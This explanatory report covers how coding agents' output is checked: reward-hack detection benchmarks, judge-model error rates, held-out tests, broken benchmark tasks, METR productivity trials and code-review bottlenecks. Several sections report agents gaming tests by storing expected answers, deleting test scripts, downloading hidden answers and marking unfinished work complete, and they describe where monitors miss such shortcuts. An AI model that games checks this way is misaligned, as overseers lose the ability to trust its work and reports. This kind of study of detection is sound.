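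**The file alert** was even less informative, and only Gemini CLI triggered it. Gemini CLI deleted the test script five or six times (the paper gives both figures), apparently to tidy up after solving the problem. It also removed the script's time limit once, but its solution would have passed the original version. Every alert therefore concerned a correct program, and none of the stored answers triggered one.

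The judge model received the problem statement and the final solution, and classified the solution as reward hacking, heuristic or legitimate. On the clear problems, GPT-5 raised one false alarm and missed no known shortcuts, while GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 made no known errors. Gabor and colleagues conclude that model judges work very well in clear cases and that held-out tests add little to them.

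That conclusion depends on very few shortcuts. The judges were scored on work by Codex and Claude Code. These agents submitted 290 solutions to clear problems, and the published rates imply that only four contained stored answers. One judge, GPT-3.5 Turbo, missed all four. The researchers read only the solutions that some check had flagged, plus a sample of the rest, so a shortcut that no check flagged would probably not appear in the results. On the nine faulty problems, every judge missed two or three shortcuts. The judges never saw the tests, so when an agent copied the wrong answer that a faulty test required, the code could look like an honest mistake.

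Held-out tests are also more useful to a developer than these results suggest. On clear problems, Claude Code submitted 33 solutions that used stored answers or heuristics. Of these, 26 failed the visible tests, so a developer would have rejected them anyway. The held-out tests caught four of the remaining seven. That helps a developer decide what to merge, even though four out of 33 is a poor result for a researcher who wants to count every shortcut.

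### Why SpecBench depends on held-out tests

Held-out tests reveal most of the failures SpecBench measures. This is compatible with EvilGenie's result because the two benchmarks contain different kinds of failure. EvilGenie's held-out tests are drawn at random from the same pool as the tests the agent sees. A program that passes the visible tests without storing their answers will usually pass the held-out ones too, so the held-out tests mainly expose stored answers, which a judge can also find by reading one short file.

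SpecBench's hidden tests mostly expose parts that don't work together. Zhao and colleagues distinguish their benchmark from ones built around test manipulation on the same basis. A judge looking for cheating would find nothing to flag in the SQL database with isolated features, but a single query that both joins and groups reveals the fault.

The invoicing developer's ten hidden tests should therefore cover different cases from the visible 40. Tests that resemble the visible ones would detect an exporter that returns stored answers, but little else. A test with a comma in a customer's name, or with a discount on a foreign-currency invoice, also checks something the agent may have honestly overlooked.

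However, a developer can't tell from a failed hidden test whether the agent cheated or honestly failed. Kezendirane (2026), in *Hacking or Just Failing?*, tested whether a language model acting as a judge can. An agent had to match orders with delivery records, and it could raise its score dishonestly by dropping difficult orders from the task or marking unfinished ones as complete. It tried this in 14 of 60 runs and failed honestly in 35. In the main test, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite caught nine of the 14 and wrongly flagged one honest failure. The much smaller Llama 3.1 8B caught four with no false alarms under one prompt, and 13 with 20 false alarms under another.

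A program with two simple rules caught all 14 and raised one false alarm. Rules only cover tricks that somebody has anticipated, but the judge, Gemini, also missed a new one. In 30 scripted runs, the agent raised the share of orders marked complete by adding extra orders to the task and completing them. Gemini usually described this accurately but never flagged it. The study is small and involves no programming, but it suggests using rules for known shortcuts and not assuming that a judge will recognise the rest.

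### Judges that read whole sessions

An agent's session is much harder to judge than a short contest solution. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) introduces TRACE, a benchmark of 517 coding sessions, 268 of which contain a shortcut. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the sessions with instructions to make the shortcuts subtle, and three software engineers checked them. The sessions average 26 messages and cover 54 types of shortcut.

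GPT-5.2, the best of six models, had a "detection rate" of 45% when it judged sessions one at a time and 63% when it compared them in groups. This rate is a macro F1 score, not the share of shortcuts caught. It combines the share of shortcuts caught with the share of flags that were right, and averages the result with the equivalent score for honest sessions. On the full dataset, a judge that called every session honest would score about 33%. Claude Opus 4.5 came close to calling every session honest when it judged them one at a time. It raised no false alarms but missed most of the shortcuts.

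Comparison probably helps because the honest sessions show the judge what normal work looks like. Models also did better when a group contained more honest sessions. A team could apply this by giving a judge several pull requests at once, although ten long sessions can fill a 200,000-token context window.

The judges were fairly good at identifying edited tests and code aimed at particular test cases, but much worse at identifying shortcuts that are visible only from context, such as using leaked information. They also tended to excuse a shortcut if the user had accepted it or the agent had disclosed it, so a developer who typed "looks great" without reading the code could make a judge less likely to flag a shortcut in it. A second opinion from another model may not help much, because the three best judges agreed on 90.9% of the sessions and so must have shared many of their mistakes.

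A judge also needs the right records. *BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which agents had to work out which telecom records belonged together. One agent solved it from the data, while another downloaded the hidden answers from a public repository and converted them to the required format. Both received full marks, because the finished file doesn't show where the answers came from. Using records from the test infrastructure, the researchers' system was 96% accurate at identifying which runs had used an exploit, compared with 36% for a detector that had only the transcript. The researchers were testing their own system, so the size of the gap needs independent confirmation, but logs of file and network access are easy to keep.

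A model that judges code fixes can become less reliable when the coding agent improves. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026), three models read bug reports and the fixes proposed by 35 versions of a simple coding agent, then judged whether each fix worked without running the code. They accepted more of the failed fixes when a more capable agent had written them, and the same pattern appeared with eight configurations of another agent. Stronger agents may write wrong fixes that look more convincing, though the study can't establish the cause. A team that upgrades its coding model should therefore measure its judge's error rate again.

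### What a flag is worth when shortcuts are rare

Even a fairly accurate judge raises many false alarms if most of the work it checks is honest. Suppose a team has 1,000 patches, 50 of which contain a shortcut. Its judge catches 63% of the shortcuts and wrongly flags 5% of the sound patches. (The 63% is only illustrative, since TRACE's figure measures something else.) On average, the judge will raise

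50 × 0.63 = 31.5 correct flags and 950 × 0.05 = 47.5 false ones.

That makes 79 flags, about 40% of them correct, and 18.5 shortcuts go undetected. False alarms outnumber correct flags because there are 19 sound patches for every shortcut.

Some newer judges are better. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) reports the error rates of four open models on 1,577 coding runs. The table applies those rates to the same 1,000 patches.

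| Judge | Shortcuts caught | Honest work flagged | Flags per 1,000 patches | Flags that are right | Shortcuts missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illustrative judge | 63% | 5% | 79 | 40% | 18.5 |
| Qwen3 235B | 67.3% | 3.5% | 67 | 50% | 16.4 |
| GLM 5.1 | 67.0% | 4.2% | 73 | 46% | 16.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 87.1% | 4.7% | 88 | 49% | 6.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 84.2% | 11.1% | 148 | 29% | 7.9 |

In the original test, more than 90% of Kimi's flags were right, because about 37% of the runs contained shortcuts. (Both figures follow from the published scores.) If only 2% of a team's patches contained shortcuts, close to the rate of severe cases Transluce found in real sessions, about 27% of Kimi's flags would be right. A vendor's figure for how often its judge's flags are right is therefore of little use unless the vendor also reports how common shortcuts were in the test.

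The illustrative judge is still useful because it reduces the number of patches that need close inspection from 1,000 to 79. Shortcuts make up 2% of the unflagged patches, compared with 5% of all patches. But a team that merges every unflagged patch will merge the 18.5 shortcuts the judge missed, so it should also read a random sample of the unflagged patches.

A second stage can remove many of the false alarms. *FrogNano* (2026), which describes the training of a small coding agent, picks out suspicious runs with rules that take little compute, then passes those runs to a judge. The judge's prompt includes a warning that "most candidates are false positives" and an instruction to discard them. This leaves people with less to check, but the judge can't catch shortcuts that the rules missed. Gabor and colleagues similarly suggest sending the judge only work that fails a held-out test.

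Companies that run their own models can also look for shortcuts in the model's internal computations. The best detector in the study by Jiang and colleagues used both these computations and features of the finished files. It caught 99% of shortcuts while flagging 1% of honest attempts. At those rates, about 84% of flags would be right in the 1,000-patch example. But the detector had been trained on the same kinds of shortcut it was tested on, and related detectors did noticeably worse at catching test tampering when they hadn't been trained on it. The invoicing firm can't use this method with Claude Code or Codex because it has no access to those models' internal computations.

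### What maintainers reject after the tests pass

Human reviewers can judge whether a change is good enough to merge, which shortcut detectors don't address. In a March 2026 study by METR, four maintainers from three Python projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) judged roughly half of the agents' test-passing patches unfit to merge. They reviewed 296 agent-written patches, which addressed 95 issues, and 47 human-written patches, without being told which came from agents. Of the agent patches, 265 had passed the automated grader. The agents used five models, the oldest of them Claude 3.5 Sonnet from mid-2024.

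To adjust for the maintainers' strictness, METR divided each model's approval rate by 0.68, the rate for the human patches. If maintainers would merge 34% of a model's patches, for example, its adjusted score is 50%. On this scale, the maintainers' scores averaged 24 percentage points below the automated grader's.

The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* stresses that many of the rejections were for functional errors, not style. The mix of reasons varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the grader much more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet but also produced more patches that passed without working properly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mostly in code quality.

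Overly strict reviewers don't seem to explain the gap. METR repeated the analysis with a looser standard, counting any patch that a maintainer rated at least 80% of the way to being mergeable. About 85% of the human patches met that standard, but the agents' scores were still about half their scores from the grader.

METR doesn't claim that the agents are incapable of writing mergeable patches, because the agents had no chance to revise their work after review, as human contributors normally do. It expects better prompting to fix many of the problems. Other features of the study could bias the result in either direction. The maintainers may have recognised some of the old human patches, which would make the human baseline too high, but METR also told the maintainers to ignore missing tests, which favoured the agents.

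The study had no category for cheating, so its results don't show how many of the rejected patches were shortcuts. But even a perfect shortcut detector would not flag unintentional bugs or clumsy design, so a team that checks only for cheating would still merge patches with those problems.

### Tests that reject correct code

Tests can also fail good work. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* examines SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of 731 public tasks that OpenAI had previously recommended. An automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. Codex-based agents then investigated these under a researcher's supervision, and five engineers reviewed each one separately. The agents' review found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the benchmark), and the engineers found 249 (34.1%). OpenAI therefore estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and has withdrawn its recommendation.

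Some tests were too strict, requiring implementation details that were not in the prompt. Some prompts left out requirements that the hidden tests enforced, and others pointed the agent towards the wrong behaviour. Other tests checked too little, so incomplete fixes passed. The engineers named this as the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agent-assisted review.

A benchmark score can therefore be too high or too low. The best models passed 80.3% of the tasks. If only 70% are sound, at least 10% of the tasks were broken and a model passed them anyway, because the tests were weak or because the model guessed or remembered a detail missing from the prompt. Overly strict tests seem to be less of a problem in SWE-bench Verified, where people had already screened out many bad tasks. METR's maintainers looked at patches that the tests had rejected for 27 of its issues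 and found a valid patch for only one of those issues.

Overly strict tests can also encourage shortcuts, because an agent may have no honest way to pass a test that arbitrarily accepts only one of several correct answers. On EvilGenie's nine faulty problems, Codex stored answers in four cases, Claude Code in three and Gemini CLI in two. On the 145 clear problems, the three agents together did so only four times. Nine problems are too few for a precise rate.

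The invoicing developer may have written such a test. One of the 40 tests compares the exported file with a correct one, but a comma-separated file can be correct with or without quotation marks around every value. An exact comparison would reject one of those versions. The test should read both files as a spreadsheet would and compare the values. If the accountant's software needs the quotation marks, the developer should say so in the request.

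## How much time checking takes, and what it does to output

Held-out tests and automated judges can save a reviewer some reading, but somebody still has to decide whether the invoicing export is acceptable. Suppose a colleague reviews the pull request. The review has five parts, shown here with made-up times.

| Part of the check | What the reviewer does | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Recovering the intent | Finds out what the export should do, including that it must skip draft invoices | 4 |
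| Reading the change | Goes through the new export module and the edits to existing files | 8 |
| Running it | Exports a few invoices and opens the file in a spreadsheet | 3 |
| Requesting corrections | Describes the comma problem | 2 per round |
| Checking again | Rereads the changed code and repeats the export | 8 per round |

If half of all changes need one round of corrections, a change takes the reviewer an average of

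4 + 8 + 3 + 0.5 × (2 + 8) = 20 minutes

so one reviewer can clear three changes an hour. If every change needs a round, the average rises to 25 minutes and the reviewer clears only 2.4.

This checking takes the same time however fast the agent writes code. An agent may fix the comma problem in two minutes where a person would need an hour, but the reviewer still has to describe the problem and check the fix. Finding out the reason for a design choice may even take longer with an agent. A human author usually remembers it, but an agent may have lost it when the harness compacted its context, and the developer who assigned the task may never have known it.

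### Where the time went in METR's 2025 trial

Hardly anyone has timed these parts separately. The closest measurement comes from METR's early-2025 trial, in which experienced developers took 19% longer with AI. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), who report the trial in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recorded the developers' screens and labelled their activity about every ten seconds.

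The 16 developers worked on large, mature open-source projects that they had contributed to for five years on average. Each developer listed real tasks and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI for each task. They completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without. When they could use AI, they mostly chose the Cursor editor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which are far weaker than current models.

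The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. A task that would take an hour without AI took them about 71 minutes with it, but they thought it had taken about 48. Outside experts did no better. Economists predicted a saving of 39%, and machine-learning researchers predicted 38%. The developers were fairly good at forecasting which tasks would take longest, and were wrong mainly about the effect of AI. Some said working with AI took less effort, which might make the time seem shorter, but the researchers found no clear evidence on that.

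The time-use figures come from 74 usable recordings, or 84 hours of video. With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information, and more of it prompting, waiting, reading the AI's output and doing nothing visible. Reviewing and cleaning up that output took 9% of their time, and waiting took 4%. In the 71-minute task, that would be about six minutes of checking and three of waiting, so checking alone doesn't explain the 11 extra minutes. Much of the checking was also wasted, because the developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and most said they had to make major changes to the code.

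The true share of time spent on checking was probably higher than 9%, because the researchers counted testing and debugging as a separate activity. They also measured only the time of the developer who did the task, leaving out any time colleagues spent reviewing the result. That omission matters more now that an agent can produce a whole pull request while its user does something else.

Becker and colleagues think the setting contributed to the slowdown. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code and had strict standards, many of them not written down where a model could read them. AI also slowed developers more on tasks they knew well. The trial is good evidence that AI slowed these people down on these projects in early 2025, but weak evidence about its effect on a small new application like the invoicing firm's, even in that period.

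### The follow-up and its minus signs

METR reports a negative percentage when AI makes a task shorter. Its measure is

S = (average time with AI ÷ average time without AI) − 1

so S = −18% means that a task takes 82% as long with AI. The table compares the 2025 trial with the experiment that METR began that August, in which it brought back ten of the original developers and recruited 47 new ones.

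| Developers | Change in task time | Confidence interval | A one-hour task takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% | 71 minutes |
| Returning developers, from August 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% | 49 minutes |
| New developers, from August 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% | 58 minutes |

Both of the later intervals include zero, so the data are compatible with a large saving, no effect or a small slowdown.

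The plus and minus signs in these results are easy to misread. METR wrote of "a speedup of -18%", which a reader could take for a slowdown. One website that reposted METR's *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026) describes the chart's 2025 slowdown as a speedup. Bowley (2026), in *METR’s developer productivity research*, objects to posts that make a different mistake, presenting the follow-up as proof that AI makes developers 18% more productive. METR considers its data too weak to support that.

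The tasks that developers held back probably hide part of the saving. One developer avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 by hand. Suppose developers held back one task in five, and AI would have halved the time for each. If AI saved 4% on the tasks they did submit, the average over all tasks would be

0.8 × 0.96 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.868

or a saving of about 13%. The experiment would have missed two thirds of it.

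Other problems are harder to correct for. METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably drove away some developers who would have accepted a few slow tasks for more money. One participant completed none of the tasks assigned as "no AI". Some said the finished work differed in quality or in the number of tests, so tasks that took the same time didn't always produce equivalent work. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) estimates the overall time saving at about 6% in the raw data, and at about 20% under assumptions chosen to favour a large saving. The 20% figure gives a sense of how much selection could hide, but it isn't a best guess.

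*Modelling variation in the METR uplift study* argues that the 2025 trial is still the best evidence on developer productivity, and that nobody is likely to repeat its measurements because developers now use AI so widely.

### A comparison between two models

METR has since given all participants the same task in a pilot, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, published on November 30, 2026. Participants had eight hours of active working time to speed up a model-training script, and METR randomly assigned them to use Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. The Fable group matched the Opus group's eight-hour result in about 4.4 hours, or about 1.8 times as fast.

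Everyone in the pilot used AI, so the 1.8 figure compares the speed of Fable users with that of Opus 4.6 users. Calculating the speedup over working without AI would also require knowing how much Opus 4.6 speeds people up or slows them down. If Opus made people 1.2 times as fast on this task as they would be without AI, Fable would make them about 2.2 times as fast. If Opus made them 0.8 times as fast, Fable would make them about 1.4 times as fast.

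The task is also unusually easy to check. A participant can run the script and time it to see whether a change made it faster, though they should also check that it still trains the model properly. The invoicing developer has no such measurement, so a stronger model may save them less time.

### More code, but not more finished work

In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) studied whole companies to find out whether faster coding leads to more software. The August version of their paper covers 718 firms that use Jellyfish, a service that tracks engineering teams' work. It draws on about 300 million events between January 2021 and March 2026, ranging from code edits to project completions.

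Firms adopted AI tools at different times, partly because security checks and legal approval took longer at some than at others. The two economists used these differences in timing to estimate the tools' effect. Suppose one firm gives its engineers agents in March and a similar firm does so in September. If pull requests rise by 28% at the early firm between March and August and by 5% at the late one, the 5% is roughly what would have happened anyway, and the agents' effect is about 23 percentage points. Chen and Stratton combined many comparisons of this kind, a method called staggered difference-in-differences. It works only if pull requests at the firms would have followed similar trends without the tools. A firm that bought agents because it was about to start a big project would break that assumption.

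| Outcome | After adopting tools that suggest code | After adopting agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code added | +12%, not significant | +30% |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | +9% | +20% |
| Pull requests | +5%, not significant | +23% |
| Finished work | No significant change | No significant change |

The rise in pull requests looks credible. Pipeline Mag's *A Better Coding Model Didn't Get Developers More Work Merged* (2026), an AI-written article, reports that Microsoft researchers found that engineers who had adopted Claude Code or GitHub's Copilot CLI merged about 24% more pull requests.

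Chen and Stratton measured finished work by counting resolved items in Jira, a program in which teams list their tasks. An item normally counts as resolved once its code is running in the live product. They could rule out an increase of more than 12% in resolved items from using agents. The true effect could still be 6%, for example, which would be valuable to many firms but well below the increase in code. They also checked whether firms had started to put more work into each item, and found no sign of it.

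Chen and Stratton blame code review for much of the gap. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer, reviewers wrote more comments and a larger share of pull requests needed revision. According to Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026), also AI-written, reviewers requested nearly twice as many changes per pull request, although the pull requests were no larger. That suggests poorer first drafts, but some of the increase could come from stricter approval rules that firms introduced after outages. Woodruff's *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (2026) reports that Chen and Stratton issued a revised version on November 14, with data up to August 2026, so the newest estimates may differ from those in the August version.

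Slow review is unlikely to be the whole explanation. A firm can also run out of design decisions, time to test with customers, or features that anyone wants. The extra code may also include tests and documentation that nobody would list as a separate item in Jira.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang found a similar gap between the growth in coding and the growth in finished software. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* reports that in their study AI tools increased coding activity by up to 180%, projects by 50% and releases by 30%. Developers therefore did up to about 2.2 times as much coding per release as before (2.8 ÷ 1.3). Releases vary in size, though, so some probably contained more than earlier ones did. The tools also led to more app store releases, but without a matching rise in downloads or user reviews.

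Even people who expect large gains from AI don't treat an increase in code as an equal increase in output. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, concluded that coding agents had at least doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers, provided that each line was as good and as concise as before. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with both the assumptions and the conclusion.

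### How a small increase clogs a review queue

A reviewer who has enough time on average can still build up a long queue, because changes arrive unevenly. If no changes arrive in one hour and five arrive in the next, the reviewer can't use the first hour to check them.

The simplest model of this needs only two numbers. Let λ be the average number of changes that arrive per hour and μ the average number that the reviewer can clear. If λ is smaller than μ, the average time from a change's arrival to its clearance, including the review itself, is

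W = 1 ÷ (μ − λ)

The reviewer who averages 20 minutes per review can finish three an hour, so μ = 3. At two arrivals an hour, the delay, W, is 1 ÷ (3 − 2) = 1 hour. If arrivals rise 35%, to 2.7 an hour, the delay more than triples, to 1 ÷ (3 − 2.7), or about 3.3 hours.

| Arrivals per hour | Share of time the reviewer is busy | Average number of changes open | Average time to clearance |
|---|---|---|---|
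| 1.5 | 50% | 1 | 40 minutes |
| 2 | 67% | 2 | 1 hour |
| 2.5 | 83% | 5 | 2 hours |
| 2.7 | 90% | 9 | 3 hours 20 minutes |
| 2.9 | 97% | 29 | 10 hours |

The formula assumes that changes arrive at random and independently of one another. It also assumes that review times follow an exponential distribution, with many short reviews and a few very long ones, and that one reviewer takes changes in order and does nothing else. The averages apply only once the queue has settled, which could take many working days at 2.7 arrivals an hour.

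Some of these assumptions make the delay look too long. If every review took exactly 20 minutes, the average time to clearance would still rise steeply, from 40 minutes at two arrivals an hour to 1 hour 50 minutes at 2.7. If two reviewers shared a single queue of 5.4 changes an hour, the average time to clearance would be about 1 hour 45 minutes, roughly half what it would be if each worked alone with 2.7 an hour.

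Assuming a full-time reviewer underestimates the delay. According to Pipeline Mag, at one of the firms Chen and Stratton studied, a junior engineer could produce many commits quickly, but only one senior engineer could approve changes to the project, and that engineer looked at them about once a week. A change submitted at a random time would then wait about half a week on average before the review started, however short the review was.

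Extra corrections lengthen the review queue as much as extra pull requests do. If agents raise the number of pull requests by 23%, from 2 an hour to 2.46, the average time from arrival to clearance rises from 1 hour to 1 hour 50 minutes. If the reviewer also has to ask for twice as many corrections, each change takes 25 minutes instead of 20, and the reviewer clears only 2.4 an hour. Because that is fewer than arrive, the queue grows until the firm adds reviewers or slows the agents, or until the reviewer reads less carefully.

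### A company that doubled its pull requests

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software firm from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the firm's chief technology officer told its engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged.

The company met the target in the tenth month. The average active developer opened 44.3 pull requests in April 2026, up from 21.2 a month in early 2025. The researchers compared each developer with colleagues in the same month and attributed a gain of about 1.5 times to adopting and using the tools. They couldn't say how much of the rest was due to AI. The developers don't seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces, because the median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61. But the researchers had no data on completed tasks,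 so the doubling doesn't contradict Chen and Stratton's finding that more pull requests need not mean more finished work.

The number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level and the number of people reviewing them to only 1.5 times, so there were about twice as many pull requests per reviewer. The company handled the increase mostly by moving review to AI tools. People reviewed more pull requests than before, but a smaller share of the total.

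| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any review by a person | 89% | 68% |
| A review in which a person wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| An automated review by AI | about 19% | about 84% |

The number of pull requests with written comments rose by a factor of about 1.7, as estimated from these figures (3.1 × 21 ÷ 39), or about 1.1 per reviewer. So each person gave roughly as many detailed reviews as before, even as more changes arrived. The median reviewer likewise stayed at about three commented reviews a month, while approvals without a comment doubled.

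He and colleagues found that pull requests the company had labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer to go from the first human review to the merge. They see this as a sign of the bottleneck. But they compared pull requests by the same author in the same month and adjusted for size, and a crowded queue should delay AI-written and other pull requests about equally. The delay more likely comes from the changes themselves, which may be harder to understand or need more discussion. Consistent with this, reviewers wrote about 9% more comments on them. Elapsed time includes waiting, so the result doesn't show that reviewers spent 20% more time working on each one.

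Studies disagree on whether AI-written code needs more rounds of correction. He and colleagues found no difference. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) found 11.8% more rounds when people reviewed AI-generated code, and Chen and Stratton found that a larger share of pull requests needed revision. The disagreement may come from the company's review habits, since a team that approves half of its pull requests without a comment isn't likely to ask for many corrections.

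Developers still have to check what automated reviewers suggest. In *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, developers adopted 16.6% of the code suggestions from AI reviewers, compared with 56.5% of those from people. Someone has to read even the AI suggestions that get rejected. The AI suggestions that developers adopted tended to add more length and complexity to the code than adopted suggestions from people, which leaves the next reviewer with more to read.

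The thinner review had no obvious effect on quality at the company. Developers didn't have to undo a larger share of changes, and they were no more likely to fix a bug shortly after merging AI-written code than to add a feature. Those figures would probably show a sudden collapse in quality, but they might not show a slow increase in hidden faults or in code that nobody understands. The company was an unusually favourable place for AI, with unlimited tool budgets and many new projects, so other firms shouldn't expect to double their pull requests in ten months.

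### When the author is the only reader

On public GitHub, changes often don't have to wait for review because nobody else has to approve them. Hua (2026), in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, examined 2,019 pull requests by Claude Code users and found that 95% were merged by the person who opened them and 90% had no approval from another account. The median time from opening to merging was under half an hour.

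*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) similarly finds that agents' pull requests on public GitHub merge faster than human ones and are reviewed less often, though the share with no review has been falling. This doesn't necessarily contradict what He and colleagues found, because a fast merge by the author doesn't show how easy the code was to check. The author may have tested the change for an hour before opening the pull request, or may not have looked at it at all.

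Merge counts can also fail to reflect differences between models. On June 12, 2026, a US export-control order cut off access to Claude Fable 5 for 19 days, and most of its users switched to Claude Opus 4.8, which scores about 11 points lower on SWE-Bench Pro. Hua followed 297 Fable users through the suspension and compared them with 8,908 developers who had used Opus 4.8 but never Fable. With Fable available, the share of pull requests merged within a week was 1.4 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval −1.4 to +4.3). The Fable users opened about as many pull requests per day during the suspension (5.0) as after it (5.2).

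This contradicts METR's pilot less than it seems to. Fable's users were already getting 92.7% of their pull requests merged before the model came out, so even a perfect model could have raised that rate by only about seven percentage points. Hua had no record of people's hours or how hard their tasks were, so a developer who finished the same five changes three hours earlier would look the same in the data.

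### What surveys can add

Many of the figures about trust and checking come from surveys that vendors paid for. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored a survey of 377 people that LeadDev published in 2026 (Kerner, 2026, *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*). In that survey, 45% of respondents called review capacity the biggest bottleneck in delivering software, and only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones. It also found that 47% worked in organisations that use coding agents to review code those same agents wrote, while 14% had clear standards for reviewing such code that everyone applied.

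The 45% figure is consistent with the company records, so the sponsor probably didn't invent the problem. But the survey measured opinions, not how many minutes a review takes, and many careful engineers wouldn't say they were "very confident" in human-written code either. METR's 2025 trial is a good reason to distrust estimates of time in particular, since even after weeks of experience its developers were wrong about whether AI sped them up or slowed them down.

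Figures that vendors take from their own records don't rely on people's memory, but they have other problems. Platform Engineering (2026) reports on an analysis of 20 million pull requests by Jellyfish's head of research, which found that teams that use AI heavily have about twice as many pull requests and complete them 24% faster. Chen and Stratton also used Jellyfish data and found slower reviews. They looked at how each firm changed after it adopted the tools. This method is better suited to finding out what AI caused than comparing teams, because teams that use AI heavily may differ from others in many ways, such as having newer code or more reviewers.

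Jellyfish's account of its own engineers is more informative because it includes a result that doesn't help sales. Engineers who used the AI reviewer Bugbot shipped about twice as many pull requests as their colleagues, but their median pull request took 17.8 hours to complete, compared with 5.5 hours for the others. Jellyfish attributes the longer completion time to competition for human reviewers. In any stable queue, the average number of open items equals the rate at which they arrive multiplied by the average time each one stays. If the average completion times are close to the medians, a Bugbot user had about 2 × 17.8 ÷ 5.5 ≈ 6.5 times as many pull requests open at once as a colleague who didn't use it.

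In a May 2026 survey, METR asked separately how much faster AI made people and how much more valuable their work became. The two can differ a great deal. An agent might build the invoicing developer a sales dashboard in an hour instead of two days, but if the firm would never have spent two days on a dashboard, it has gained much less than two days of useful work. METR warns that people answer such questions inaccurately, and treats the results as a supplement to other evidence.

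## Running several agents at once

A developer who starts an agent on a 25-minute task has nothing to review for 25 minutes, so the obvious next step is to start another. Several coding agents run at the same time by one person or team are often called an agent fleet. In *From one Claude Code session to a team of agents*, Corwin (2026) describes going from an hour a night on a single feature of a hobby game to agents that run around the clock on several computers. Corwin now merges about eight pull requests a day and spends an hour each evening playing the game to see whether it works. That is a reasonable check for a hobby game, but the invoicing firm would also have to read the changes, and each extra agent adds more to review.

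### From a task list to merged code

Suppose the firm has four jobs waiting: the invoice export, a login bug, a slow tax report and a new layout for printed invoices. One developer could run them in parallel like this:

1. **Divide the work.** The developer looks for tasks that touch different files. The export and the printed layout both use the function that formats amounts of money, so only one of those agents should have permission to change it.
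2. **Isolate the copies.** Each agent gets its own copy of the code and its own branch, a line of changes that Git, the program most teams use to track versions, keeps separate until someone merges it. In a shared copy, one agent's half-finished edit could make another agent's tests fail.
3. **Start the agents.** Each request names the task, the folders the agent may edit and the tests it must pass.
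4. **Answer questions.** The tax-report agent may ask whether cancelled invoices count, and then it does nothing until the developer notices.
5. **Review each result.**
6. **Merge one branch at a time.** Once the first branch is in, the other three are based on an old version of the code. Each agent has to take in the new version and run its tests again.
7. **Resolve conflicts.** Git stops the merge if two branches changed the same lines.

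Git can't detect every conflict. If one agent changes a function to return cents instead of euros, and another agent's new file still treats the result as euros, the two branches merge cleanly and the totals come out 100 times too large. Each branch passes its own tests before the merge, so only a test on the combined code would reveal the fault.

Good boundaries seem to prevent many clashes. The developers of Bernstein, a tool for coordinating agents, gave each of ten agents one feature to build for a release and one folder where it could add code. Nine stayed inside their folders, and none touched another agent's module. The developers were reporting on their own product, though, and the features may have been unusually easy to separate.

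### One person or a coordinating agent

In the workflow above, only the developer knows about all four tasks. Alternatively, a lead agent can keep track of them, so the developer has one conversation instead of four. *Claude Code Swarms* (Osmani, 2026) describes how a lead agent in Claude Code can assign work to teammates that run in parallel and coordinate with one another.

A lead agent can answer the question about cancelled invoices immediately, if it knows the answer. But if it has misunderstood the instruction to skip draft invoices, it can pass the mistake on to every helper. The developer also still has to review the finished work, and four changes take about as long to read however the agents were organised. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) recommends starting with the simplest arrangement that could work and watching for problems. For four unrelated jobs, that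 would be four independent agents.

A coordinator makes more sense when the parts of a project depend on one another, but agents are still poor at such projects. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), groups of 10 to 80 Claude agents spent 12 hours building a text-based fantasy game, with a shared forum and code repository. The researchers told some groups to form teams, gave others a list of roles, and gave the rest a "CEO" agent that assigned the work. The choice of arrangement made little difference. All the games were bad, with confusing interfaces and play too fast for a person to follow.

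The models differed in how they combined their work. With 80 agents, Sonnet 4.6 opened 876 pull requests and Opus 4.6 opened 980, but both groups merged only a small share, often because the changes conflicted and the agents abandoned them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of theirs, largely by staying out of one another's files. Only the Sonnet 5 agents both shared files and merged most of their work. A high merge rate can therefore mean that agents coordinated well or that they rarely worked on the same files.

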